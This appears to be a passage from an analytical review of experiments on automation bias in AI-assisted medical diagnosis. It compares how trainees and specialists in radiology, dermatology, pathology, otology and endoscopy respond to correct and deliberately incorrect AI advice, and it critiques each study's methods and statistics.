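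*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports the view of Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna who wrote an editorial on the study, that experienced radiologists judged the false alarms well but fell into automation bias when the AI missed a cancer. A simpler explanation would also fit the two main results: if readers were generally more reluctant to recall women in the second session, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. The unaided session always came first, so that reluctance could partly have come from practice, or from a general sense that the AI would catch anything important.

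Whichever explanation is right, long experience did not prevent the loss. The study had no junior readers, so it cannot show whether they would have lost more. But the advantage of experience, which was clearest for grades that were too high, may not extend to cases where the system flags nothing.

### Student and qualified radiographers

Radiographers take X-rays, and in Britain some also interpret them. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, published in 2025 using answers from 2021, compared 54 student radiographers with 40 qualified ones. Most worked or studied in Britain or Ireland. Participants judged whether each of three examinations of arms, hands or fingers, drawn at random from a set of 21, showed an abnormality. In this judge-first study, they answered unaided, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, then saw the AI's answer and confidence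 level.

The AI had performed well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations, so the study was useful for seeing how people use a poor system.

| Group | Unaided, where the AI was wrong | After wrong advice | Unaided, where the AI was right | After right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 59.0% | 49.4% | 44.3% | 57.3% |
| Qualified radiographers | 68.6% | 64.3% | 50.5% | 65.2% |

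Wrong advice lowered the students' accuracy by 9.6 percentage points and the radiographers' by 4.3. The students said the AI's verdict had changed their diagnosis 32.7% of the time, against 19.3% for the radiographers, a statistically significant difference. They also trusted the AI more while using it, at 3.5 out of five against 3.0. Yet they did not benefit more from correct advice, which raised their accuracy by 13.0 points and the radiographers' by 14.7.

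Without AI assistance, both groups were more accurate on the examinations that the AI got wrong than on those it got right. This is unusual, because people and AI systems often make mistakes on the same images. The AI was therefore misleading readers on cases they found relatively easy.

The gap between the students' 9.6-point fall in accuracy and the radiographers' 4.3-point fall is weaker evidence than it looks. The unaided figures count a separate answer for every image, but the AI gave one verdict per examination, so the before and after figures cover different numbers of judgements. The published percentages are also not simple totals. In the raw totals, the students had 81 of 146 answers right before the advice and 26 of 53 after it, a fall of about 6 points. The radiographers had 66 of 109 right before and 22 of 39 after, a fall of about 4, which leaves a gap of only about 2 points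 between the groups. The radiographers' higher accuracy was also not statistically significant in any condition.

Viewing conditions were also poor. Because of the pandemic, participants used their own devices, and about 43% used a mobile phone. Students ranged from first-years to those about to qualify, and some radiographers had been qualified for a year or less, which would make any effect of experience harder to detect.

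The students' willingness to switch was also more reasonable than their losses suggest. Across all examinations, they were 49.9% accurate without the AI, which was itself 57% accurate. With its advice they reached 54.3%, slightly less than if they had copied it every time. The radiographers were about as accurate as the AI on their own, at 57.4%, and reached 64.9% by using its advice selectively.

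### Deference or missing skill

A junior reader who answers wrongly after wrong advice may have changed a correct answer or may have been wrong from the start. Of the three main experiments, only the radiography study recorded unaided answers. On cases where the AI was wrong, the students trailed the radiographers by 9.6 points before the advice and 14.9 points after it, so about two thirds of the final gap was already there.

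The proportion is similar for grading in the written breast cases, where early residents were 31 points behind with right advice and 47 behind with wrong advice. Right advice probably helped the weaker group more, so the gap in unaided skill may have been larger than 31 points. For management decisions, the gap was 13 points with right advice and 44 with wrong advice, so most of it appeared only when the advice was wrong. Trainees perhaps feel least entitled to disagree about what to do next. The gap cannot be split this way in the mammography experiment, because right suggestions lifted all three groups to about the same score and nobody read without AI suggestions.

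In all three experiments, the AI was also wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Its advice was wrong on 30% of the test mammograms, half of the judgements about written cases and 43% of the X-ray examinations. Some readers evidently noticed, because trust in the AI fell over the three X-ray examinations, from 4.1 to 3.4 out of five among student radiographers and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified ones. The experiments may therefore underestimate how often juniors defer to a system that is rarely wrong.

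*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026) shows how a lack of skill can lead readers to defer to AI. Ten residents with three to 12 months of breast imaging experience graded 223 breasts alone, then graded them again four weeks later with a commercial AI system. They changed 9.7% of their grades overall, 3.6% of the grades they had been most confident in, and 23% and 27% of those at the two lowest confidence levels. Of the 216 changed grades, 131 moved closer to the verdict of two specialists and 80 moved further away.

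The residents also had to give a reason for each change. They attributed about a third of their grade changes to trusting the AI over their first judgement, and about another third to the AI pointing out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, they gave trust in the AI as the reason 83% of the time. The study planted no wrong advice, and it showed residents their earlier answers, which probably encouraged them to keep those answers. The results still suggest that juniors defer to the AI most when they are least sure, and a junior with little training is unsure of more cases.

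An experiment on brain scans comes closest to isolating deference to AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 scans. Three were residents with no more than a year in neuroradiology, three were qualified radiologists and three were qualified neuroradiologists. Each read every scan once alone and once with a commercial AI tool, at least four weeks apart. On half of the scans, the AI had marked a harmless spot as an aneurysm.

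Without AI, the three groups judged these harmless spots about equally well. The residents were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 judgements, the radiologists in 18 and the neuroradiologists in 19. When the AI wrongly flagged the spots, the residents were certain in only 7 of 30 and the radiologists in 14, while the neuroradiologists stayed at 19. Since the residents had matched the specialists without AI, their drop must have come mainly from the AI. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times, up from nine without AI. The groups were tiny, though, and the study did not test what happens when the AI misses an aneurysm.

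The same residents also benefited most from deferring. Alone, they found only 69% of the real aneurysms, while both groups of qualified readers found at least 94%. With the AI, the residents found all of them. Across three residents and 12 aneurysms, that is about 11 more detections, but also 12 more unnecessary MRI recommendations. The trade-off would be much less favourable in ordinary practice, where aneurysms are rare. Kim and colleagues estimate that only around one in ten of such a system's alerts would be real, and a resident who accepts true alerts because the AI raised them will tend to accept false ones too.

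## Specialists misled in chest radiology, dermatology and pathology

The AI's false flags had no effect on the three neuroradiologists in the aneurysm experiment. But in larger experiments with radiologists, dermatologists and pathologists, specialists followed a good deal of wrong advice, though usually less often than other doctors. Some seem to have followed it while doubting it.

### Radiologists and other doctors reading chest X-rays

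*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh et al., 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. All the doctors read the same eight cases online. Each case had an X-ray, a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis with supporting findings. Six of the suggestions were right and two, chosen at random for each doctor, were wrong.

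Human experts wrote all of the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI model and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The researchers described both sources as performing as well as experts in the field.

| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected neither wrong suggestion | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Rejected one of the two | 44.2% | 40.9% |
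| Rejected both | 28.3% | 17.3% |
| Accuracy with wrong advice | 50% | 38% |
| Accuracy with right advice | 90% | 75% |

The radiologists were 40.1 points less accurate with wrong advice than with right advice, and the other doctors were 37.5 points less accurate. The radiologists were more accurate than the other doctors by 13 points when the advice was wrong and by 15 when it was right. Their training made them better at reading chest X-rays, but the quality of the advice affected their accuracy as much as it affected the other doctors'.

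Each X-ray came with correct advice for some doctors and incorrect advice for others, so differences in image difficulty cannot explain the 40-point gap, as they might in the mammography experiment. It is less clear how much of the gap is harm from incorrect advice. Every doctor saw advice from the start, so there were no unaided answers for comparison, and some of the gap may come from correct advice helping doctors.

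The scoring also overstates both groups' accuracy, because a doctor who rejected wrong advice got credit for a correct diagnosis whatever they proposed instead. A radiologist who disagreed with a false diagnosis of pneumonia and then missed a collapsed lung would count as correct. True accuracy with wrong advice is therefore probably lower than 50% and 38%. The other doctors probably gained more from this rule, since their alternative diagnoses were more likely to be wrong.

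Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who never rejected wrong advice "susceptible" and those who always did "critical". Each doctor saw only two wrong suggestions, so these labels are weak evidence about any individual. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of rejecting each wrong suggestion, about a quarter would reject neither and a quarter would reject both, which is close to what happened. None of the characteristics the researchers measured, including years of experience, predicted which doctors would be susceptible.

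### Doubting advice and following it anyway

Doctors can notice that advice looks wrong without overriding it, and the chest X-ray experiment measured something close to each step. Besides giving a diagnosis, the doctors rated the advice from one to seven on whether they agreed with it, found it useful, trusted its source and would consult that source again. Radiologists rated wrong advice one point lower than right advice, while the other doctors rated it only 0.4 points lower. The radiologists were clearly better at telling good advice from bad, yet they accepted about half of the bad advice.

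The one-point drop in the average rating of wrong suggestions does not prove that the same radiologist both doubted a suggestion and accepted it. The average would also fall by one point if half the radiologists rejected a wrong suggestion and rated it two points lower, while the other half accepted it and rated it normally. The doctors' confidence is better evidence. Both groups of doctors were significantly less confident in their diagnoses when those diagnoses were wrong, so some of those who followed bad advice probably had doubts that were too weak to change their answer.

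Radiologists rated advice about half a point lower when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but they were no more accurate with it than with advice labelled as coming from a colleague. The label did not significantly affect the other doctors' ratings or accuracy. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a radiologist who is sceptical of AI will catch more of its errors. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that the ratings did not reflect what the radiologists thought.

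The wrong advice did the most damage on two cases that the researchers chose to test known blind spots, the area behind the heart and the tops of the lungs, which radiologists learn to check deliberately. Radiologists may have less reason to keep looking once they are given a complete and plausible diagnosis. The wrong suggestions were also more persuasive than many real errors would be, because the researchers supplied findings to support each one and asked six more radiologists to confirm that it was plausible.

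The radiology group was open to residents, and 68% of its members were between 25 and 34 years old. They had specialist training in the task, but many were early in their careers, and a group of senior chest radiologists might have done better. The doctors also did the whole exercise online in 10 to 15 minutes, with no patient at risk. Even so, 39 of the 138 radiologists rejected both wrong suggestions, so it was possible to catch the errors in this format.

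### Skin lesions and a deliberately faulty AI

In dermatology experiments, readers usually judge each case alone before seeing the AI's advice. In one of the largest, *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues recruited 302 readers from 41 countries, including 169 board-certified dermatologists, 77 dermatology residents and 38 general practitioners. The readers sorted images of pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses, first alone and then with an AI that had scored 80% on a standard test. When the AI showed a probability for each diagnosis, the readers' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%.

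The least experienced readers changed their diagnosis on 26.0% of all images and the experts, who had more than ten years' experience, on 14.7%. These rates include images on which the reader and the AI already agreed. Novices make more mistakes, so they disagree with a good AI more often and have more chances to switch. Some of the gap would therefore exist even if novices and experts were equally likely to defer to the AI when they disagreed with it.

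Tschandl and colleagues also looked only at disagreements. Experts who disagreed with the AI's top diagnosis switched 29.8% of the time when they were confident and 53.9% when they were not. The least experienced readers tended to accept the AI's diagnosis even when they were confident in their own. The researchers treated quick answers as confident ones instead of asking readers how confident they were, which is reasonable but imperfect, since people can also answer quickly because they are careless or tired. There were only 15 experts, and the 95% confidence intervals for their two rates, 14% to 45% and 33% to 75%, overlap. The same pattern is much more certain across all 302 readers, who changed 14.7% of their confident diagnoses and 37.5% of the others.

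AI support raised experts' accuracy by 13.4 points when they were unsure but lowered it by 0.7 points when they were confident. Tschandl and colleagues conclude that confident experts should ignore the AI or not consult it. This rule would also protect experts from the AI's errors on cases they find easy, but not on cases that puzzle them. On those cases, experts followed the AI in more than half of disagreements, and a wrong suggestion is hardest to recognise.

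The researchers then tested the effect of faulty AI advice. Whenever the AI had favoured the correct diagnosis, they rearranged its probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis had the highest. The 155 readers in this test had gained a median of 9.5 percentage points with the normal AI. With the faulty AI, they lost a median of 6.3 points compared with working alone. Readers at every level of experience were susceptible, including those with more than ten years in the field.

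This manipulation made wrong advice harder to reject than a typical AI error in one way and easier in another. Readers were more likely to switch when the AI gave its top diagnosis a much higher probability than theirs, and they usually kept their own diagnosis only if the AI ranked it second or third. Rearranging the probabilities could make a wrong answer look as certain as a right one, so readers could not treat low confidence as a warning. But a random wrong diagnosis will sometimes be absurd, and experts can dismiss an absurd one more easily than the plausible mistakes real systems make.

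### Dermatologists in 2025 and 2026

Later experiments have found very different reversal rates among specialists with similar experience. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, recruited 223 dermatologists in 2023, mostly through the German dermatologists' professional association. The dermatologists had an average of 15.5 years of experience. They rated each of 24 skin lesions on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant", saw the AI's rating on the same scale, and could then adjust their own. The researchers invented the AI's answers, made five of the 24 wrong, and told the dermatologists beforehand that the system was about 80% accurate.

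The 223 dermatologists received wrong advice on 1,115 judgements. Before seeing it, they had been right on 569 of these, and they changed 82 of those correct answers to wrong ones, a reversal rate of 14%. That is about a quarter of the rate among the students and primary care doctors in the eardrum study. After the advice, 625 of the 1,115 judgements were wrong, but 543 of those had already been wrong before it. Accuracy on these images therefore fell only from 51.0% to 43.9%.

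The dermatologists' low reversal rate seems to have come mostly from a general unwillingness to change their answers, not from skill at recognising bad advice. When they started out wrong and the AI was right, they corrected only 10% of their answers, so they were slightly more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong suggestion than a wrong answer for a right one. Küper and colleagues found that they moved their sliders only very slightly further towards correct advice than towards incorrect advice.

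*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) uses public data from five human–AI experiments, including one with dermatologists and one in which people without special training judged art. In the art experiment, the participants who held up best against misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct. Liu therefore argues that any test of resistance to bad advice should also report how much people gain from good advice.

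Dermatologists with more years in practice trusted the AI and relied on it only slightly less. By lowering trust, another 20 years of experience would raise the share of correct answers that a dermatologist kept by about two percentage points. Küper and colleagues also found no significant difference between dermatologists with up to five years of experience and the rest in how much the AI improved their accuracy.

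*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a further experiment, which found specialists much easier to mislead. Of the 46 doctors working in dermatology who took part, 43 had finished their specialist training, and 20 of those had practised for at least ten years since. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease rather than judging images. After answering alone, they saw the answer of a system that searched clinical guidelines and a textbook and passed the relevant passages to Llama-4 Scout, a language model that a hospital could run on its own computers. The system cited passages for its answer, and doctors had to say whether each passage supported it before giving their final answer.

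Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 cases the doctor had been right and the system was wrong, and the doctors gave up their correct answer in 17 of these, a reversal rate of 35%. Nearly all of these reversals came when the doctor thought that a citation backed up the wrong answer:

| Doctor's view of the cited passages | Cases | Correct answer kept | Correct answer abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
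| At least one supported the AI's wrong answer | 23 | 8 | 15 |
| None supported it | 25 | 23 | 2 |

In this experiment, doctors who noticed that something was wrong nearly always acted on it. Those who were misled had generally missed the problem, taking a passage about the right disease or drug as proof of an answer it did not establish. In the chest X-ray experiment, by contrast, some doctors seem to have doubted the advice but followed it anyway. The procedure may explain this difference, since a doctor who has just written that the sources do not support an answer will find it awkward to adopt that answer.

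The link between citations and reversals is less certain than it looks in the table. The doctors judged the passages after seeing the system's answer, so the answer may have persuaded some of them to read the passages generously. Supportive-looking citations were not randomly assigned, and 48 cases is a small number. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of harm are imprecise and cannot establish cause.

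The reversal rate was 14% for German dermatologists looking at skin lesions and 35% for dermatology doctors answering written questions. The difference more likely comes from the advice than from experience, since both groups consisted mostly of established specialists. The German dermatologists saw only a position on a scale, from a system they knew to be wrong about one time in five, and could check it against the image. The other doctors saw a definite answer with passages from medical sources attached, on questions that often depended on a fact they might not remember. Specialists may resist incorrect advice better on judgements they make by eye every day than on facts they would normally look up.

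### Tumour cell estimates, with and without a countdown

Pathologists, who diagnose disease by examining tissue, often have to estimate quantities by eye. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues that found a 7% automation bias rate, they estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample. This percentage matters because some genetic tests work only if the sample contains enough tumour. One kind of DNA sequencing needs at least 25%. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage in a sample below that threshold, the laboratory may run the test anyway, miss a mutation because there is too little tumour DNA, and wrongly conclude that the patient has none.

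Of the 28 participants, 25 were pathologists, two were pathology residents and one was a non-physician member of staff. Fifteen had worked in the field for more than 15 years. They made estimates from 20 images on their own and, two weeks later, from the same 20 with help from a real AI model. About half of the AI's estimates were highly accurate and the others were substantially too high or too low, largely because many of the images came from collections the researchers had not used to train it. In each round, participants had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

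The AI made participants' estimates more accurate on average. Without a countdown, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. But when the AI's advice led participants to switch sides of the 25% threshold, which decides whether a genetic test is reliable, the change was more often harmful than helpful. Of the 67 such switches, 29 corrected a mistake and the other 38 were the harmful ones that make up the 7% rate.

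An incorrect AI estimate can reverse a pathologist's correct decision even if the pathologist only partly adopts it. Rosbach and colleagues modelled each final estimate as a weighted average of the participant's earlier estimate and the AI's, and found weights of 0.55 and 0.44. This is an example of anchoring, in which a number that someone has just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. Suppose that a pathologist correctly judges a sample to be 20% tumour and the AI says 40%. Averaging the two gives 30%, which is over the threshold, so the compromise reverses a correct decision. The anchoring was weaker when the AI's estimate was worse than the participant's own, but it was still present, so the pathologists seem to have discounted poor advice without disregarding it completely.

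The true reversal rate must be higher than 7%, because the 38 harmful switches could only have happened where the participant was initially right and the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold. If the AI was on the wrong side for five of the 20 images, for example, there were at most 140 such readings, and the reversal rate was at least 27%.

Time pressure did not make people follow wrong advice more often, as Rosbach and colleagues had expected it would. Participants made 19 harmful switches in 280 readings with the countdown and 19 in 280 without it. They did rely more on the AI across all readings. On a scale from zero (ignoring the AI) to one (adopting its estimate), their average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. In the weighted-average model, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the weight of their own estimate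 fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

The harmful switches were no more common under time pressure, but there were signs that they were worse. The final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), the first report of the experiment, gives reliance in these cases as 0.65 with the countdown and 0.58 without it. But there were only 19 cases on each side and the errors varied widely, so the eight-point difference in error could easily be chance.

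The countdown was also fairly mild. Pathologists normally make these estimates quickly, and when participants worked alone, the countdown raised their average error by less than two points. The researchers acknowledge that a timer on each image does not reproduce the time pressure of real practice, which comes from a pile of cases that must be finished by the end of the day. Some earlier studies of automated aids in other settings found that people rely on them more when hurried, while others found that they rely on them less. The evidence from pathology supports a modest increase in reliance under time pressure, but it does not show how specialists behave after several hours of heavy workload.

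### Experience and confidence among pathologists

More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Rosbach and colleagues sorted them into four bands (under five years, five to ten, ten to 15, and more than 15), and each step up was associated with a fall of 0.06 in reliance on the zero-to-one scale. This implies a gap of 0.18 between the least and most experienced, which is substantial relative to the average reliance of about 0.5. Only two participants were in the lowest band, so most of the evidence comes from comparing those with five to ten years of experience with those who had more than 15.

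The reliance score has a weakness that could produce some of this effect. It is defined as:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

Here "first" is the estimate that the participant made alone two weeks earlier, "final" is the estimate made with the AI's help, and the vertical bars mean the size of a difference regardless of direction. Someone who estimates 40% alone, sees an AI estimate of 60% and then answers 30% has moved away from the AI but still scores 0.25. So anyone whose judgement varies from one week to the next will appear to rely on the AI to some extent. Experienced pathologists are probably more consistent, and that alone would lower their scores.

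Lower reliance also doesn't necessarily mean better resistance to errors, because the score covers good advice as well as bad. Rosbach and colleagues point out that experienced pathologists may underuse accurate suggestions. They did not report whether experience reduced the 38 harmful switches, which are too few to divide among four bands of experience. Their model of experience also did not include the countdown, so the study does not establish whether senior pathologists keep their independence when they are hurried.

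Participants who had been more confident when working alone relied on the AI slightly less, as the dermatology results would suggest. But those who were more confident in their answers while using the AI relied on it more. Seeing a number close to their own may have reassured them, or they may have trusted the AI and become surer of whatever answer it gave. In either case, a pathologist's confidence after seeing the AI's answer is a poor sign that they have checked that answer.

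Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, used the tumour cell task to study what happens when the AI repeats a pathologist's mistake. The more closely the AI's estimate matched a participant's own wrong estimate, the more the participant aligned with the AI, and their confidence generally rose. Time pressure weakened this link, although it increased reliance overall. The paper also cites an ear-infection study by Rosenbacke in which almost no doctor revised a wrong diagnosis after the AI had confirmed it. These confirmed errors made up two thirds of all errors in that study. A reversal rate excludes them because the reader was already wrong before the AI gave advice.

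### Lung and throat biopsies

Newer pathology studies have used stronger AI and had pathologists give diagnoses instead of percentages. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which eight board-certified pathologists diagnosed 658 cases both with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. With AI, the group's accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%. The four pathologists with more than five years' experience in the subspecialty gained 4.4 percentage points, and the four with less gained 12.5.

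The AI rarely led the pathologists to abandon a correct diagnosis. Their final answer matched a wrong answer from the AI in 93 readings, but the same pathologist had been right without the AI in only 12 of these. In the other 81, they had also been wrong without it, which suggests that the AI tended to fail on cases that the pathologists also found difficult. The 12 reversals came from more than 5,000 paired readings, but the trial planted no errors, so the pathologists had far fewer chances to be misled than participants in the experiments with invented advice.

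A small number of errors can still do serious harm if they involve missed cancers. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) examined this with biopsies from the larynx (voice box). Eight pathologists from different French hospitals, three of them specialists in head and neck pathology, graded 115 slides with and without AI. The grades were normal tissue, low-grade dysplasia (mildly abnormal cells), high-grade dysplasia and invasive cancer. The AI showed each grade with a confidence score and a label of high or low confidence.

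Between them, the pathologists read 312 cancer slides in each round, and they missed about 54 cancers without the AI and 35 with it. Nineteen of the 35 misses were on the six slides where the AI had also missed the cancer. The pathologists read those six slides 48 times in total, so they caught the AI's mistake in the other 29 readings. In five of the 19 misses, the pathologist had recognised the cancer when working alone.

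The pathologists dealt much better with false alarms. The AI wrongly called three high-grade lesions cancer, twice with high confidence, and the pathologists corrected all three. Experienced breast-screening readers showed the same pattern with a commercial AI system. A pathologist can check a claim of cancer by looking for the features that define it, but when the AI's grade is too low, they have no particular place to look.

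The head and neck specialists were also misled, but their mistakes were less dangerous. One accepted the AI's grade of high-grade dysplasia for a cancer, an error that would still lead to follow-up. Another rejected the AI's grade of low-grade dysplasia and chose high-grade, which was closer but still wrong. A recently certified pathologist and a community pathologist who did not specialise in the head and neck accepted grades of low-grade dysplasia or normal tissue. This is weak evidence, because it rests on a handful of readings and the AI's suggestions were not equally far from the truth on every slide. It fits the idea that specialist training limits how far wrong advice pulls a reader from the correct diagnosis, even when it does not prevent the error.

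All six cancers that the AI missed carried a low-confidence label. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues concluded that the less experienced pathologists did not take this label into account, despite having received a written guide and a video tutorial on the system. The researchers propose making low-confidence predictions more conspicuous, for example with a pop-up alert, but they did not test this. The chest X-ray results give some reason for caution, since doctors often followed advice that had left them less confident in their own diagnosis.

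## Specialists who reject correct advice, and what explanations change

Specialists sometimes discount an AI's advice in general. Some radiologists underweighted CheXpert's predictions, and others rated chest X-ray advice lower when it was labelled as coming from an AI. Jackson and colleagues found 11 studies of how expertise affects what clinicians do with AI advice. In four, experts followed the AI less often than novices did, and the other seven found no clear relationship. Following the AI less often is only useful if the suggestions experts reject are mostly wrong.

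### Professors and residents reading ear images

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked three professors of otology (ear medicine), five senior residents and five junior residents to diagnose 100 eardrum images as showing a perforation, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Three months later the same readers diagnosed the images again in a different order, this time with an AI's diagnosis. The AI was right on 95 of the 100 images and gave no confidence score or explanation. Of the readers' 1,300 unaided diagnoses, 499 had differed from the AI's.

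| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% |
| Initially disagreed with the AI | 76 of 300 | 187 of 500 | 236 of 500 |
| Then adopted its diagnosis | 65.8% | 84.0% | 79.7% |
| Right after rejecting its diagnosis | 42.3% | 46.7% | 16.7% |

The professors resisted the AI most, and more than half of their rejections ended in a wrong diagnosis. The senior residents were 14 points less accurate than the professors without the AI, but four points more accurate with it.

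These figures mix disagreements where the AI was right with disagreements where it was wrong. Yi and colleagues do not separate the two, but their totals allow a close estimate. The AI was wrong on five images, so the three professors faced wrong advice 15 times. They must have initially disagreed with it 14 or 15 times, and they then adopted its wrong diagnosis twice. The same calculation for each group gives the share of disagreements in which readers switched to the AI's diagnosis. The results are ranges because the totals do not include the exact number of times a reader and the AI made the same mistake.

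| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted the AI's diagnosis when it was right | 77–79% | 90–94% | 82–85% |
| Adopted the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong | 13–14% | 20–26% | 36–53% |

The professors were the hardest to mislead, and the junior residents adopted wrong diagnoses roughly three times as often. But the professors were no better than the senior residents at telling good advice from bad. The gap between the two rows is about 64 points for the professors, 64 to 74 for the senior residents and 29 to 49 for the junior residents. The professors differed from the senior residents in being more sceptical of all advice. Because the AI was right 19 times in 20, they lost more by rejecting correct advice than they gained by rejecting wrong advice.

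In most of the errors that remained with AI help, the correct diagnosis was on the screen. This is true of at least 27 of the professors' 31 final errors, 20 of the senior residents' 31 and 50 of the junior residents' 67. Across all readers, 384 wrong diagnoses became right in the second session and 46 right ones became wrong. In 33 of those 46, the reader's first diagnosis had matched the AI's, so the reader gave up a correct answer that the AI supported. Yi and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary inconsistency of people who judge the same image three months apart. Wrong advice could have caused at most the other 13 changes from right to wrong.

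These findings rest on only three professors and five images that the AI got wrong. The standard of correctness may also have favoured the AI. Two otologists labelled both the 7,335 training images and the 100 test images, and the researchers discarded any image on which the two disagreed. The AI therefore learned these two specialists' labelling habits. The professors matched their labels only 78.7% of the time, even on images that the two had agreed on, so some of the "correct" advice that professors rejected may have reflected the otologists' labelling conventions.

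### Experts and non-experts watching endoscopy videos

*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) analysed an experiment in which 22 endoscopists looked for early cancer and precancerous tissue in videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. They judged each video with and without an AI that highlighted suspicious areas. In 165 of 1,034 decisions (16%), the examiner was wrong although the AI was right. In 154 of those 165, the examiner had also been wrong without the AI.

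Roser and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm, and suggest that experienced examiners are especially prone to it. Their counts are enough to calculate rates for each group.

| | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 68% | 71% |
| Right with AI | 75% | 74% |
| Wrong answers corrected when the AI was right | 70 of 183 (38%) | 16 of 57 (28%) |
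| Right answers abandoned when the AI was right | 6 of 457 (1%) | 5 of 183 (3%) |
| Right answers abandoned when the AI was wrong | 15 of 52 (29%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |

The experts corrected fewer of their mistakes, which fits the idea that they were more reluctant to take advice. But wrong advice led them to abandon correct answers at the same rate as the non-experts, so their reluctance did not protect them. When the AI was right, both groups still ended with a wrong answer about 19% of the time.

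The evidence that experts were more averse to the AI's advice is weak. Roser and colleagues report that, when the AI was right, experts were significantly more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one, and non-experts were significantly more likely to change a wrong answer to a right one. These are the same comparison, so both have the same p value, 0.042. When the AI was right, five of the 21 answers that experts changed were changed for the worse, against six of the 76 that non-experts changed. An exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives a p value of about 0.06. The group sizes are also unclear. Roser and colleagues list four experts and 18 non-experts, but 282 expert decisions and 752 non-expert decisions would fit six experts and 16 non-experts judging 47 videos each.

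According to the paper's abstract, examiners changed 9% of initially correct diagnoses to incorrect ones, but that figure is 11 of the 122 changes they made in either direction. Of the 710 diagnoses they got right without the AI, they got 31 (4%) wrong with it.

Experts were more confident in their answers than non-experts, with or without the AI, regardless of how well they performed. In interviews afterwards, many participants could not give a specific reason for disregarding the AI and said only that it "did not feel right". On these videos that feeling was usually wrong, though such a feeling may reflect real skill that an examiner cannot put into words. When examiners were wrong without the AI and stayed wrong with it, the AI was right 154 times and wrong 79 times.

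Roser and colleagues suggest that examiners might do better to trust the AI blindly, and estimate that this would have produced about 16% more correct assessments. Their estimate omits the 55 decisions in which examiners were right and the AI was wrong. Copying the AI every time would have gained 165 correct answers and lost those 55, a net improvement of about 11 percentage points. That is still nearly twice the six points examiners gained by using the AI as they saw fit.

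### Radiologists and a language model's diagnoses

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI*, tested six radiologists on 500 written descriptions of brain scans. The radiologists diagnosed the cases alone and then, at least six weeks later, with help from DeepSeek-R1, a language model released in January 2025. The model proposed one diagnosis for straightforward cases and three possibilities for hard ones, and showed its reasoning. Accuracy rose from 74.6% to 90.6%, with the largest gains among junior radiologists.

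Junior radiologists changed their diagnosis on 30.0% of the reports and senior radiologists on 21.2%. Most changes in each group were improvements. Averaged over the two groups, radiologists changed 128 of the 500 diagnoses, 104 from wrong to right and 24 from right to wrong.

The juniors also had more mistakes to correct, so, as in the skin lesion experiment, these rates do not establish which group was more deferential. The results for one disease do hint that the juniors relied too much on the model. Accuracy improved for every disease except subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), and the juniors accounted for most of that failure. The model sometimes mistook this bleed for a subdural one, which lies in a different layer, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the juniors repeated the mistake.

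### Do explanations help readers spot bad advice?

The brain MRI model showed its reasoning partly so that radiologists could check it. Other systems provide a heatmap over the image or similar images from past cases as an explanation. A specialist should be able to recognize a poor explanation that a novice may find convincing.

Explanations have had mixed effects on clinicians' accuracy. Of the 13 studies of this that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, five found that explanations improved performance with AI, six found no effect and two found that explanations worsened it. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept incorrect advice.

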